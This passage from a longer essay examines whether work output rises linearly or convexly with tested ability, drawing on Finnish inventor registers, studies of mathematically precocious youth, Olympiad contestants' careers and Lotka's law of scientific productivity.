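The dispute is about how steep the line is and does not bear on whether it is straight. But the less steep the line, the less a constant-percentage curve could differ from it. If the average manager produces 100 units and output rises 28 percent per SD, managers at +3 SD produce 184 units on a straight line and 210 on a constant-percentage curve. At 11 percent per SD, they produce 133 and 137.

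### Normal or heavy-tailed performance

All these calculations use the SD of output, which is a sensible measure if performance roughly follows a normal curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argue that performance does not. They collected 198 samples with 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and measured performance by such things as publications, award nominations, votes and home runs. They then tested whether a normal curve or a power law fitted each sample better. In a power law, extreme values are far more common than on a normal curve, and a small minority accounts for much of the total. The power law fitted better in 186 of the 198 samples, according to WGBH's *Put Away the Bell Curve* (2014).

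If they are right, the 12 percent example is doubtful. Some power laws have infinite variance, so the SD never settles on a value as the sample grows, and a formula that multiplies by the SD gives no stable answer.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) reply in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme skew may come from the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They list seven conditions that a measure must meet to support conclusions about the distribution of job performance. Two of these are that the measure must reflect behaviour and must add together many behaviours.

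A hypothetical example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose 1,000 singers are equally good, and each has a 1 percent chance of an award nomination every year for 20 years. On average, 818 will never get one, 165 will get one and 17 will get two or more. The distribution of nominations is very skewed, although the singers do not differ in ability. If the measure instead added up hundreds of ordinary tasks, luck would mostly average out, and equally good singers would have similar totals.

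The sample of researchers left out the many who had never published an article in a leading journal of their field. A distribution without its lower part will look less like a normal curve, whatever its original shape. Votes and nominations are also rewards from a contest rather than amounts of output.

The test is also weak because O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only two distributions. They showed that the power law fits better than the normal curve, which is easy to do with long-tailed data. They did not test the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable is normally distributed. That distribution is also skewed but has a finite SD.

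On balance, Beck and colleagues have the stronger case for ordinary jobs. O'Boyle and Aguinis studied unusual occupations, where one person's work can reach a very large audience or a few people win most of the prizes. Their results show that psychologists should not assume that performance follows a normal curve in such fields. But neither paper settles how output rises with ability, since a heavy tail can come from luck as well as talent.

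### Whether supervisors' ratings hide a curve

O'Boyle and Aguinis left out supervisors' ratings because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, or adjust the ratings afterwards to fit one. This practice leads to the most serious objection to the finding of linearity. If the rating scale understates the differences between top performers, a study that uses ratings may find a straight line even when output rises convexly with ability.

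Forcing ratings onto a bell curve can make a convex relationship look linear. Suppose output is log-normal and rises by a constant percentage with each additional point of ability. Ratings that rank workers by output but follow a normal distribution are then equivalent to the logarithm of output, so they rise in a straight line with ability.

A ceiling on ratings also flattens the curve. In the example with a validity of 0.3, supervisors might give the same top mark to everyone whose performance is more than 1.5 SD above average, about 7 percent of workers. If the true relationship is a straight line, the ratings will then rise about a fifth less steeply at +3 SD of ability than at the average. If performance instead rises by a constant 12 percent per SD of ability, the true slope is 40 percent steeper at +3 SD than at the average, but the ceiling removes most of that difference from the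 ratings.

The ceiling could not hide a very steep curve so easily. If workers at +1 SD averaged 120 units and those at +2 SD averaged 207, about one in six of the first group and nearly nine in ten of the second would get the top mark. On the straight line, fewer than one in five workers at +2 SD would get it. That jump would be hard to miss in a smoothed plot of 5,000 soldiers, about 110 of whom would score above +2 SD on a normal curve. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that the relationship is exactly linear, but it gives little support to the idea that the most able workers produce several times as much as everyone else.

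Studies that measure work more objectively help only in part. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reports that ability predicts performance on work samples, in which people carry out job tasks under test conditions, even better than it predicts supervisors' ratings. So ratings lose some information about ability. Much of the effect comes through learning, because more able people know more about the job, and people who know more do it better. But work samples also have a ceiling, since nobody can do better than complete every task correctly.

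Counted output has no such ceiling, but the main studies that use it do not test the shape of its relationship with test scores. Hunter and colleagues measured how much output varies between workers in the same job, and O'Boyle and Aguinis measured how it is distributed, without relating it to test scores. Telling a straight line from a constant-percentage curve would require test scores and counted output for many thousands of people who do comparable work.

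## Tested ability and becoming an inventor: Finland and the United States

Patents are a countable measure of output, and economists can use registers to match them to test scores for hundreds of thousands of people. In Finland, the chance of becoming an inventor rises convexly with the test score. But when an outcome is rare, its probability can curve steeply upward even if the underlying trait rises linearly with the score, so we have to work out how much of the steepness comes from rarity alone.

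### The Finnish data

In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) combined tax and census records, the army's test scores and patent applications to the European Patent Office. Their sample contains 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984. They counted as inventors the 4,754 men (1.3 percent) who had invented at least once by 2012.

The Finnish study measured ability with the visuospatial part of the army's test, in which the test-taker picks the piece missing from a pattern. The researchers preferred it to the verbal and arithmetic parts because schooling seems to affect it less. They report that men at the very top of this scale are five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle.

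The paper also lists what share of inventors and what share of other men fall in each score group, so we can calculate the chance of becoming an inventor in each group. It is below 1 percent in every group under the median and 4.9 percent in the top 5 percent. Terviö, who studied the earnings of Finnish conscripts, gives a similar figure below the median but about 7 percent at the highest score. That is more than five to six times the chance in the middle, which would be about 5 percent. His figure could still be right for the single highest score, since fewer men reach it than are in the top 5 percent.

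### Why a rare outcome rises steeply

Suppose everyone has some level of inventiveness, and only people above a high threshold become inventors. Let inventiveness be 0.4 times the ability score, measured in SDs, plus independent noise that represents other influences such as interests, upbringing and luck. If both parts are normally distributed and the total variance is 1, the noise has an SD of √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.917. Average inventiveness rises linearly, by 0.4 for each SD of ability.

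Put the threshold at 2.33, so that 1 percent of people are inventors. Someone with ability score *s* becomes an inventor if the noise is greater than 2.33 − 0.4*s*. The chance of this is

1 − Φ((2.33 − 0.4*s*) / 0.917)

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value.

| Ability score | Chance of becoming an inventor | Added by the last SD | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 0.6% | | |
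| +1 SD | 1.8% | 1.2 points | 3.2 |
| +2 SD | 4.8% | 3.0 points | 2.7 |
| +3 SD | 10.9% | 6.1 points | 2.3 |

Each further step in ability brings a larger additional share of people over the threshold, so the curve is convex. This happens because the normal curve is thin at its far end and thickens towards the middle. To cross the threshold, a person of average ability needs noise at least 2.5 noise SDs above average, which is very rare, while a person 3 SDs above average in ability needs only 1.2.

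But the ratios shrink, so this curve lies between a straight line and one that rises by a constant percentage. It stays convex until the chance reaches 50 percent, at an ability score of +5.8 SD, which is far above almost everyone who has ever lived.

The straight line in this example depends on the scale we chose for inventiveness. If we replaced inventiveness with its exponential, so that it rose by a constant percentage with each point of ability, and moved the threshold to match, exactly the same people would become inventors. We therefore can't use a record of who has invented to determine whether inventiveness rises linearly or exponentially with ability, because the record shows only whether each person passed the threshold, not by how much.

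### How well the threshold model fits Finland

The model fits the Finnish data fairly well if the correlation between ability and inventiveness is 0.3 instead of 0.4 and the threshold matches the actual share of inventors. The table assumes that test scores follow the normal curve.

| Percentiles of the visuospatial score | Average score | Became inventors in Finland | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
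| 1–10 | −1.8 SD | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 11–20 | −1.0 SD | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 41–50 | −0.1 SD | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 61–70 | +0.4 SD | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 81–90 | +1.0 SD | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 91–95 | +1.4 SD | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 96–100 | +2.1 SD | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The model's predictions are all within half a percentage point of the actual chances, although they overstate the low chances in the bottom half of the ability distribution by a fair proportion. As the model predicts, the chance of inventing rises by a smaller ratio at higher ability. It almost triples between −1.0 and −0.1 SD but less than doubles between +1.0 and +2.1 SD.

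Above +0.4 SD, the real curve is close to a straight line, rising about 2 percentage points per SD. Aghion and colleagues plotted it by percentile, which makes it turn sharply upwards at the top. Over the whole range, it is convex on either scale because it is much flatter below the average.

The top 5 percent is a broad group, and the chance of becoming an inventor could vary within it. An earlier draft by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016), *Living the American Dream in Finland*, used data on about 700,000 men and estimated the top percentile separately. Men in that percentile were 3.9 percentage points more likely to invent than men just below the median whose parents had similar incomes and education. The difference was 2.0 points for the next five percentiles down and 1.2 points for the five below those.

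The larger jump at the top percentile comes with a larger gap in ability. On a normal curve, the three groups average about +1.4, +1.9 and +2.7 SD, so the chance of becoming an inventor rises by about 1.7 points per SD between the first two and 2.3 points per SD between the last two. The standard errors are too large to say that these slopes differ. The draft therefore shows neither a plateau nor a clear acceleration at the top. The next section covers studies of precocious students, which follow patents within the top 1 percent.

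### How much of the difference ability explains

In the 2017 paper, Aghion and colleagues compared the test score with parents' income, occupation and education, and with basic facts such as age and region. Of the variation they could attribute to one of these factors, the test score accounted for 66 percent and parental education for 16 percent. Parents' income and occupational status accounted for less than 2 percent each.

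The 66 percent is a share of a small amount. All the factors together explain only 1.7 percent of the variation in who becomes an inventor, and the test score accounts for about 0.8 percent. Ability can still matter, because when only one man in 74 invents, even a strong predictor leaves almost all the variation unexplained. Most men with a relatively high chance of inventing still don't. In the threshold model fitted above, ability explains 9 percent of the variation in inventiveness but less than 1 percent of the variation in who becomes an inventor.

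The share also depends heavily on whether the comparison includes the man's own education. The 2016 draft included it, and Aghion and colleagues credited 81.7 percent of the explained variation to education and 16.8 percent to the test score. The 2017 paper left own education out of the main comparison but added it in a later section, where education accounted for 97 percent and the test score for 2 percent.

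The three shares measure different things, so anyone quoting one should say which other factors were included in the comparison. The method attributes to each factor only the variation that no other included factor can account for. If able men invent more partly because they take science degrees, including the degree removes that part of the effect from the test score's share. The 66 percent is therefore closer to the full role of ability, while the 2 percent measures what ability adds among men with the same education.

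The detailed findings on ability come from earlier drafts, which had not been peer reviewed. The journal version, *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), shifted the focus to whether educated parents cause their children to become inventors. It covers 1.45 million men and women and uses test scores only to check the result on a subsample of men.

### Doctors and lawyers

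High scorers are not concentrated this way in every profession. In the 2017 paper, the test score accounts for 8 percent of the explained variation in who becomes a doctor and 5 percent in who becomes a lawyer. Parental education accounts for 40 percent for doctors and 53 percent for lawyers.

*The social origins and IQ of inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017), a summary of that paper, gives estimates implying that if every man scored in the top tenth, there would be 183 percent more inventors, 86 percent more doctors and no more lawyers. If every man instead had a father in the top tenth of incomes, there would be about 30 percent more inventors but over 70 percent more doctors and lawyers.

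The thought experiment should not be taken literally. Entry to Finnish law and medical schools is competitive, so if the number of places stayed the same, a cleverer population would mostly produce cleverer applicants. The visuospatial test may also be the wrong test for lawyers, whose work depends more on language.

The chance of becoming a lawyer was highest for men who scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles and lower for the top 5 percent, though the estimates at the top are imprecise. This may be because men who are very good at spatial reasoning choose engineering over law. That choice would make the chance of becoming an inventor rise more steeply with test scores, and the chance of becoming a lawyer less steeply, even if ability helped equally in both professions.

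### Education and technical jobs

Almost 60 percent of the inventors had a master's degree or doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with less than 6 percent of other men. About 11 percent of men with a master's degree in these fields became inventors, as did over 20 percent of men with a doctorate in them.

Ability affects who gets these degrees. Men in the top 5 percent of scores were 17 percentage points more likely to obtain a master's degree in some subject than men with middling scores from similar families. When Aghion and colleagues compared men with the same education, the top group's advantage in inventing fell from 3.5 percentage points to 1.6. More than half of the advantage is therefore associated with education. The remainder may partly reflect the jobs men take afterwards, since an engineer in a company laboratory has far more chances to patent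 than an equally able teacher.

Two stages of selection can produce a convex curve even if the rate at each stage rises linearly with ability. Suppose that at three equally spaced levels of ability, 5, 10 and 15 percent of men take a technical degree, and that 8, 10 and 12 percent of those with the degree go on to invent. If only men with the degree invent, the overall chances of inventing are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.8 percent, so they rise by 0.6 percentage points over the first step and 0.8 over the second. This is the multiplication of factors from the first section, with a degree and a patent in place of motivation and creativity.

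When Aghion and colleagues included all three parts of the army's test, scoring in the top 5 percent added 2.2 points for visuospatial ability, 1.9 for arithmetic and 1.5 for verbal ability. A man in the top group on all three would gain 5.6 points, compared with 3.5 in the analysis that used the visuospatial score alone. The curve for general ability may therefore be steeper than the published one.

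### Family background

Sons of the highest-earning fathers are about ten times as likely to become inventors as sons of the lowest-earning, and this curve also steepens sharply at the top. Much of this relationship reflects other differences between rich and poor families. Men with fathers in the top 5 percent of incomes are 2.5 percentage points more likely to invent than men with fathers in the bottom fifth. The gap fell to 0.7 points when Aghion and colleagues controlled for the parents' occupation and education and the son's test score.

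A comparison of brothers born at most three years apart tests whether family background also explains the effect of ability. Among these 82,054 men, a score in the top 5 percent was associated with a chance of becoming an inventor that was 3.5 percentage points higher in an ordinary comparison and 3.2 points higher within families. Anything brothers share, such as their parents' wealth or schooling, therefore explains little of the effect. The comparison can't rule out the influence of differences between brothers in ambition, health or the encouragement they get.

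Aghion and colleagues also found that having a rich father raises a son's chance of becoming an inventor more when the son is able. A father in the top 5 percent of incomes adds 0.6 percentage points to that chance for a son with a middling test score and 2.1 points for a son with a score in the top 5 percent. They take this as a sign that Finland wastes the talent of able boys from poorer homes.

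The threshold model predicts the same pattern without any special benefit to able sons, though the waste may well be real. If a rich father adds the same amount to every son's inventiveness, he brings more of the able ones over the threshold, because more of them are just below it. In the model fitted to Finland, an increase in inventiveness that adds 0.6 points to a middling son's chance of becoming an inventor adds about 2.4 points for a son in the top 5 percent, slightly more than the real difference.

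Parents' education seems to have a large effect of its own. In the 2023 article, Aghion and colleagues estimated this effect using the distance from a parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. New universities opened during the period, so some people had one nearby for reasons unrelated to their talent. Using both parents' distances, they estimated that having a parent with a master's degree raised a son's chance of inventing by 4.9 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.2 percent for sons. This estimate applies to families in which distance decided whether a parent went to university, and it ranges from 4.3 to 8.7 points depending on which parent's distance is used. Even the lowest estimate is larger than the 3.5 points for a top visuospatial score.

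For the United States, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and co-authors linked tax records and school test scores to patents. Aghion and colleagues report that this research found a child's chance of becoming an inventor depends on parental income, race, sex and childhood neighbourhood. That chance varies with parental income much as it does in Finland, although Finland has free universities and far less inequality. An early version of the American study also found that parental income matters less among children whose school performance was similar at a later age.

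That last result is hard to interpret as evidence about ability. Children from richer homes may do better at school because they are abler, because their parents and schools taught them more, or both. The later the test, the more time those advantages have had to affect the score. The Finnish comparison of brothers handles this problem better because it removes the effect of advantages the brothers shared at home.

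### One patent or many

Becoming an inventor is easier than inventing a great deal. About half of the Finnish inventors in the 2016 draft had a single patent, while 23 out of 12,575 had more than 50. A yes-or-no measure counts them all the same, so the curve leaves out most of the variation in output among inventors.

The 2017 paper therefore repeated the analysis using each man's number of patents, the citations to his most cited patent, and whether he had a patent among the 5 percent most cited. Its estimates imply that men in the top 5 percent of scores are about five times as likely to invent as men from similar families who score just below the median. They are also about six times as likely to have a highly cited patent and have about seven times as many patents on average, counting men with none.

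Patents per man are the closest measure in these data of average output at each level of ability. The estimates imply roughly 5 patents per 1,000 men at −1.0 SD, 10 at −0.1 SD, 30 at +1.0 SD and 69 at +2.1 SD. Each SD multiplies the number by about two to two and a half, so the curve is convex and close to constant percentage growth. Patents per man are better evidence of convex output than the chance of becoming an inventor, because they count a man with ten patents ten times. But they also include the effect of able men entering technical jobs, and they count trivial and valuable patents equally. How much of an invention's value goes to the inventor is a separate question about pay.

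Most of the sevenfold difference arises because high-scoring men are more likely to become inventors. Inventors in the top 5 percent of scores had only about 40 percent more patents each than inventors just below the median, or around 16 percent more per SD. That probably understates the effect of ability on an inventor's output, because men of average ability who become inventors usually have other unusual advantages, such as persistence or a job in a good laboratory, without which they would not have invented anything.

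## Differences within the top one percent: precocious students and Olympiad contestants

In Finland, the chance of inventing keeps rising into the top 5 percent of test scores, but a conscription test is poor at separating the very ablest from one another. Some psychologists have thought that differences among such people hardly matter. Under the threshold hypothesis, ability helps creative achievement up to some level, and beyond it other things such as personality and interest make the difference. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) trace the idea to the psychologists Donald MacKinnon (1962), Joseph Renzulli (1986) and Howard Gardner (1993), and Gladwell's "good-enough" hypothesis is a popular version of it. (The threshold model of inventors was a different idea. There, more ability always improves a person's chance of getting over the bar.)

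If the threshold hypothesis is true, output stops rising with ability at the top of the range. Evidence against it shows that output keeps rising there, but not whether the rise is linear or convex.

### How a study can find a false threshold

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, blame the belief in a threshold on badly designed research. They argue that detecting differences within the top 1 percent requires a test hard enough to separate these people, a large sample, outcomes that are rare or have a high ceiling, and a long gap between the test and the outcome.

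A study of the top one percent can find no relationship between ability and output, even if one exists, when its test is too easy, its outcome is one that nearly everyone achieves, or its follow-up is too short. On an ordinary school test, very able children nearly all score close to full marks, so the differences between their scores mostly reflect careless slips. If the outcome is a bachelor's degree and almost all of them get one, the degree rate can't rise much further with ability. A follow-up at age 25 misses the patents that people file at 40.

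### Children who took a college entrance test

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and it has since followed more than 5,000 people. According to *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006), the project chose participants from children who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, at about 12 or 13, four or five years earlier than usual. Children qualified to take it by scoring in the top 3 percent on a school achievement test. The SAT is hard enough at that age that their scores vary about as much as those of ordinary high school students.

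Three of the study's groups differ in how selective they were. The first, from 1972 to 1974, had 2,188 children who scored at least 390 in mathematics or 370 on the verbal part, roughly the top 1 in 100 for their age. The second had 778 children in the top 1 in 200. The third had 501 children in the top 1 in 10,000, who scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 on the verbal part.

### Comparing the quarters of the top 1 percent

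A 2009 analysis by Lubinski, presented in Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review, divided more than 2,300 participants in the top 1 percent into quarters by their combined SAT score at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent, or an income in the top 5 percent of the US population. Even the bottom quarter was far ahead of the general population. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (2005), Wai, Lubinski and Benbow had already found that scores within the top 1 percent predicted doctorates, patents, income and tenure at a top-50 university among 1,975 participants at age 33.

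These results refute a threshold at or below the 99th percentile, because above such a threshold the two quarters would do equally well. The income result also bears on the Swedish plateau, because the highest grade on the Swedish army's test covers about 4 percent of men, while the SAT, taken at age 13, distinguishes among people in the top 1 percent. Within that group, a higher score still goes with a better chance of high pay.

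More education does not fully explain the pattern. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree. At each degree level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the mathematics score at age 13.

However, comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter gives only two points, which could lie on a straight line, a convex curve or a concave one. Even results for all four quarters are hard to interpret, because the quarters are unevenly spaced in ability. In a random sample of the top 1 percent, they would average about +2.4, +2.5, +2.7 and +3.1 SD, so the gap between the top two quarters is more than three times the gap between the bottom two.

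The table shows how this affects a hypothetical study with 400 people in each quarter, about the number in Park and colleagues' sample. In this example, 3 percent of the bottom quarter and 9 percent of the top quarter hold patents.

| Quarter of the top 1 percent | Average ability score | Patent holders, straight line | Patent holders, constant-percentage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | +2.38 SD | 12 | 12 |
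| Second | +2.50 SD | 16 | 14 |
| Third | +2.68 SD | 22 | 19 |
| Top | +3.10 SD | 36 | 36 |

Even the straight line appears to rise steeply at the end when a chart spaces the quarters evenly. The two curves differ by only two or three people in the middle quarters, while chance alone typically shifts a count of 20 by four or five. A researcher would need more than ten times as many participants to tell them apart reliably.

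### The top 1 in 10,000

A wider range of ability should make a curve easier to see. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1 in 200 average 2.9 SD above the mean and the top 1 in 10,000 average 4.0 SD above it. In their 2006 review, Lubinski and Benbow reported that 30 percent of participants who had scored at least 500 on either part of the SAT held a doctorate 20 years later, compared with 50 percent of those who had scored at least 700. They put the figure for the US population at 1 percent.

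These numbers look convex. The share of people with a doctorate rises by about 10 percentage points per SD from the general population to the top 1 in 200, and by about 19 points per SD from there to the top 1 in 10,000.

The steepening depends on the sample, though. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top*, followed 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000 for nearly three decades, and 44 percent of them had doctorates. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) studied 259 people whom Duke University's talent search had selected by the same standard, and 37 percent had doctorates. The slope at the top is 13 points per SD with the first figure but below 7 with the second, which makes the curve concave.

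The next table compares the two samples on other outcomes. The tenure figure for the top 1 percent comes from Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, who followed two of the study's less selective groups for four decades.

| Outcome | US population | Top 1 in 100 or 200 | Top 1 in 10,000, Stanley's study | Top 1 in 10,000, Duke |
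|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 1–2% | 30% | 44% | 37% |
| At least one patent | 1% | – | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research university | – | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | – | – | 24% | 39% |

Outcomes differ considerably between the two samples of equally high scorers. The people in Stanley's study hold more patents and more tenured posts, while those in the Duke sample are more likely to have published. Chance can't easily explain the gap in publications, which is about four times its standard error. Perhaps the two searches attracted children with different strengths, or the researchers found publications more completely in one sample. Either way, the choice of sample changes the results about as much as the difference in ability being studied.

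Patent rates in two samples of precocious students fit different models. In Finland, the chance of inventing rose by about 2 percentage points per SD in the upper part of the range. Extending that slope in a straight line gives 9 percent at +4.0 SD, while the convex threshold model gives 14 percent. The rate was 9 percent in the Duke sample, which fits the straight line, and 15 percent in Stanley's, which fits the convex curve. The comparison is rough because it uses Finnish men and Americans of both sexes, but it shows no sign of a sudden acceleration among the most able people.

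The tenure percentages are based on only 24 people in Stanley's study and 11 in the Duke sample. The people in both samples were also about a decade younger than those in the less selective groups when the researchers counted, so more of them may have got tenure later.

Like the Finnish chance of becoming an inventor, these percentages don't measure how much each person produced. One member of the Duke sample holds 43 patents and counts the same as someone with one. The study does collect counts, and the two less selective groups had together produced 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents by about age 50, but these totals don't show how output varies with ability.

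### What schooling, recognition and interests contribute

A high score at 12 also changes a child's education. Lubinski and Benbow report that children who score 500 can learn a full high school course in three weeks at a summer programme, and those who score 700 can learn at least twice as much in that time. The faster learners may then start university and research earlier. Some of the later difference between the two groups is therefore due to teaching that the lower scorers did not get, or could not have used.

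Nature (2016) quotes the psychologist Dona Matthews, who says that tests miss many able children and that calling a child "gifted" or "ungifted" can undermine the motivation to learn. Families and schools that enter children for a talent search are probably more ambitious than average, which inflates the participants' lead over the general population. This matters less when participants are compared with each other. But unlike the Finnish comparisons, these are not between siblings, so the higher scorers may still have had more educated parents.

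Early recognition can't be the whole explanation, because people no talent search had identified did about as well. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children with 586 graduate students at leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s, the two groups were about equally successful. So a test at 12 predicted success about as well as admission to an elite graduate programme did, though the graduate students had also shown interest and persistence by gaining admission.

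People's interests and the balance of their abilities affect which field they choose. Wai and colleagues found that preferences measured at 13, together with ability, helped to predict occupation at 33. Ferriman-Robertson, Smeets and colleagues likewise write in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010) that vocational interests and lifestyle preferences matter even among the gifted. A study of 2,409 participants examined whether different patterns of talent lead to different kinds of creative work (Vanderbilt University, *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13*, 2007). Those with stronger verbal than mathematical ability tended towards the humanities, and those with the opposite pattern towards science and technology.

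Spatial ability adds information that the SAT does not provide. Of 563 participants who also took spatial tests, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication by age 48. In the 2021 review, Lubinski and Benbow report that SAT scores explained 10.5 percent of the variation in which of four fields these 160 had contributed to, and spatial ability explained another 7.5 percent. These percentages concern the type of achievement, not the amount. But they are a reason to expect a single overall score to understate how much ability matters, since two people with the same total can differ greatly in the ability their work requires.

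### Olympiad contestants

Each country sends up to six school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest. Each contestant can score up to 42 points, seven for each of six problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015. These counts can be compared with each person's score, unlike the totals for the precocious students.

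The average score was 16 points and the SD was 11. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants from the same country and adjusted for the year of the contest. Each additional point went with

- a chance of a doctorate in mathematics that was 1 percentage point higher,
- 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations,
- a chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a mark of high standing, that was 0.1 points higher,
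- a chance of winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, that was 0.03 points higher.

Each additional point is associated with 2.6 percent more publications, which compounds to a third more for an 11-point advantage. Outcomes improved across the range of scores, even though every contestant had already made a national team. This is strong evidence against a threshold above which more ability stops mattering, at least in mathematics.

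Agarwal and Gaule's charts also fit a straight line to the average logarithm of publications, which seems to support a constant-percentage curve, but this depends on how they handled people with no publications. Because zero has no logarithm, they added one to everybody's count. On that scale, going from no papers to one is as large a step as going from nine to 19, so the measure depends heavily on whether people publish at all.

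By a rough calculation, nearly four fifths of the "2.6 percent" reflects more people becoming mathematicians. If contestants without a doctorate in mathematics publish almost nothing in the field, those with one average about 2.0 on the logarithmic scale. Raising the chance of a doctorate by 1 percentage point then adds 0.020 of the total 0.026 per point scored. The rest implies that among those with doctorates, each point goes with roughly 2 to 3 percent more publications. That is still a real difference in output, but the regression assumes that this percentage is constant and does not test it.

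One finding suggests that output rises more steeply with score near the top. Points on the harder problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones, and a very high total requires solving hard problems. The last ten points may therefore predict a larger increase in achievement than the first ten. But they may also reflect a larger difference in ability, in which case output could still rise linearly with ability.

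A contest score is an imperfect measure of research talent. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* quotes the mathematician Goro Shimura, who found many exam problems artificial and thought serious students would lose nothing by ignoring the Olympiad. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that contestants work for a few hours on problems known to have solutions, whereas researchers must also choose their questions. This mismatch makes it more impressive that the scores predict anything, and the true slope is probably steeper than the measured one.

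Success in the contest might itself help a career, by creating opportunities or building confidence. Agarwal and Gaule checked this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs. The better medal made little difference, although the estimates were imprecise.

### Medallists and other mathematicians

Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who earned a doctorate in mathematics with about 89,000 other people who earned one between 1990 and 2010. Medallists, especially gold medallists, had more publications and citations than other graduates, including those from the ten leading departments. The gap was far larger for the highest honours. A gold medallist with a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten department.

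Agarwal and Gaule take this as a sign that talent may matter more for exceptional research than for routine work. But the fifty-fold ratio is weak evidence of convexity. Only about nine of the 4,710 contestants (roughly 0.2 percent) won a Fields Medal, so a few different decisions by the prize committee would change the ratio a lot. The medal also goes to very few people, so it exaggerates small differences in quality, as contests do.

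Large ratios are normal for rare outcomes, as with inventors. If research quality follows the normal curve in two groups and one group's average is one SD higher, members of that group will be about twice as likely to clear a bar that 30 percent of the other group clears. The same difference in averages will make them 18 times as likely to clear a bar that one in 1,000 of the other group clears.

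In a newer paper, *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang extend the argument to contests in other sciences and conclude that medals are a powerful early signal of scientific talent. Medals could be a powerful signal even if output rose linearly with ability, because a signal only has to separate future scientists from everyone else.

### Equal scores, unequal countries

Contestants from poor countries produce less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaule report 34 percent fewer publications and 56 percent fewer citations for contestants from low-income countries, but these figures are log differences, equivalent to about 29 and 43 percent. These contestants were also about 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics.

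Each point scored in the contest is associated with a 1.1 percentage point higher probability of earning a doctorate, so a contestant from a low-income country would need about 14 more points to make up the difference in doctorates, and about 12 more to make up the difference in publications. Coming from a low-income country therefore offsets more than one SD of contest performance, even among people good enough to represent their country. The gap in doctorates appears across the range of scores, so a high score alone does not eliminate it.

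Agarwal and Gaule could not determine the cause. Universities in poor countries may offer worse training and less attractive careers, and contestants with little money may need to earn sooner. Some may have been less interested in mathematics itself and entered mainly to get into a good university. Contestants from poor countries may also have trained harder for the contest, in which case an equal score would not mean equal ability, but Agarwal and Gaule think that rich countries probably have better training facilities.

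## Lotka's law and the output of scientists

A small minority of scientists write a large share of all scientific papers. Output is far more uneven than test scores, which follow the normal curve. If ability alone determined how much a scientist publishes, this difference would mean that output climbs very steeply with ability. If other things matter too, the same uneven output can occur with a steep curve, a straight line or no relationship between ability and output.

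### Lotka's count of chemists and physicists

Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, wanted to find out how much people of different calibre contribute to the progress of science. He counted the entries under every name beginning with A or B in the 1907 to 1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all current work in chemistry. He did the same for all the names in Felix Auerbach's tables of the history of physics, which listed only important contributions up to 1900. He credited joint papers to the senior author alone.

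In both lists, the number of people with *n* papers was about 1/*n*² of the number with one, a pattern now known as Lotka's law. The shares must add up to 100 percent, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so people with one paper should make up 6/π², or 61 percent, of all authors. People with ten papers should make up a hundredth of that, or 0.6 percent.

| Number of papers | Inverse-square law | 6,891 chemists | 1,325 physicists |
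|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| More than 100 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0% |

The law fits well for small numbers of papers and badly for large ones. Lotka fitted a straight line to the counts on logarithmic scales, using only chemists with up to 30 papers and physicists with up to 17. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) points out that this left out a sixth of the chemists' papers, and that statisticians now consider a straight-line fit on logarithmic scales an unreliable way to identify a power law.

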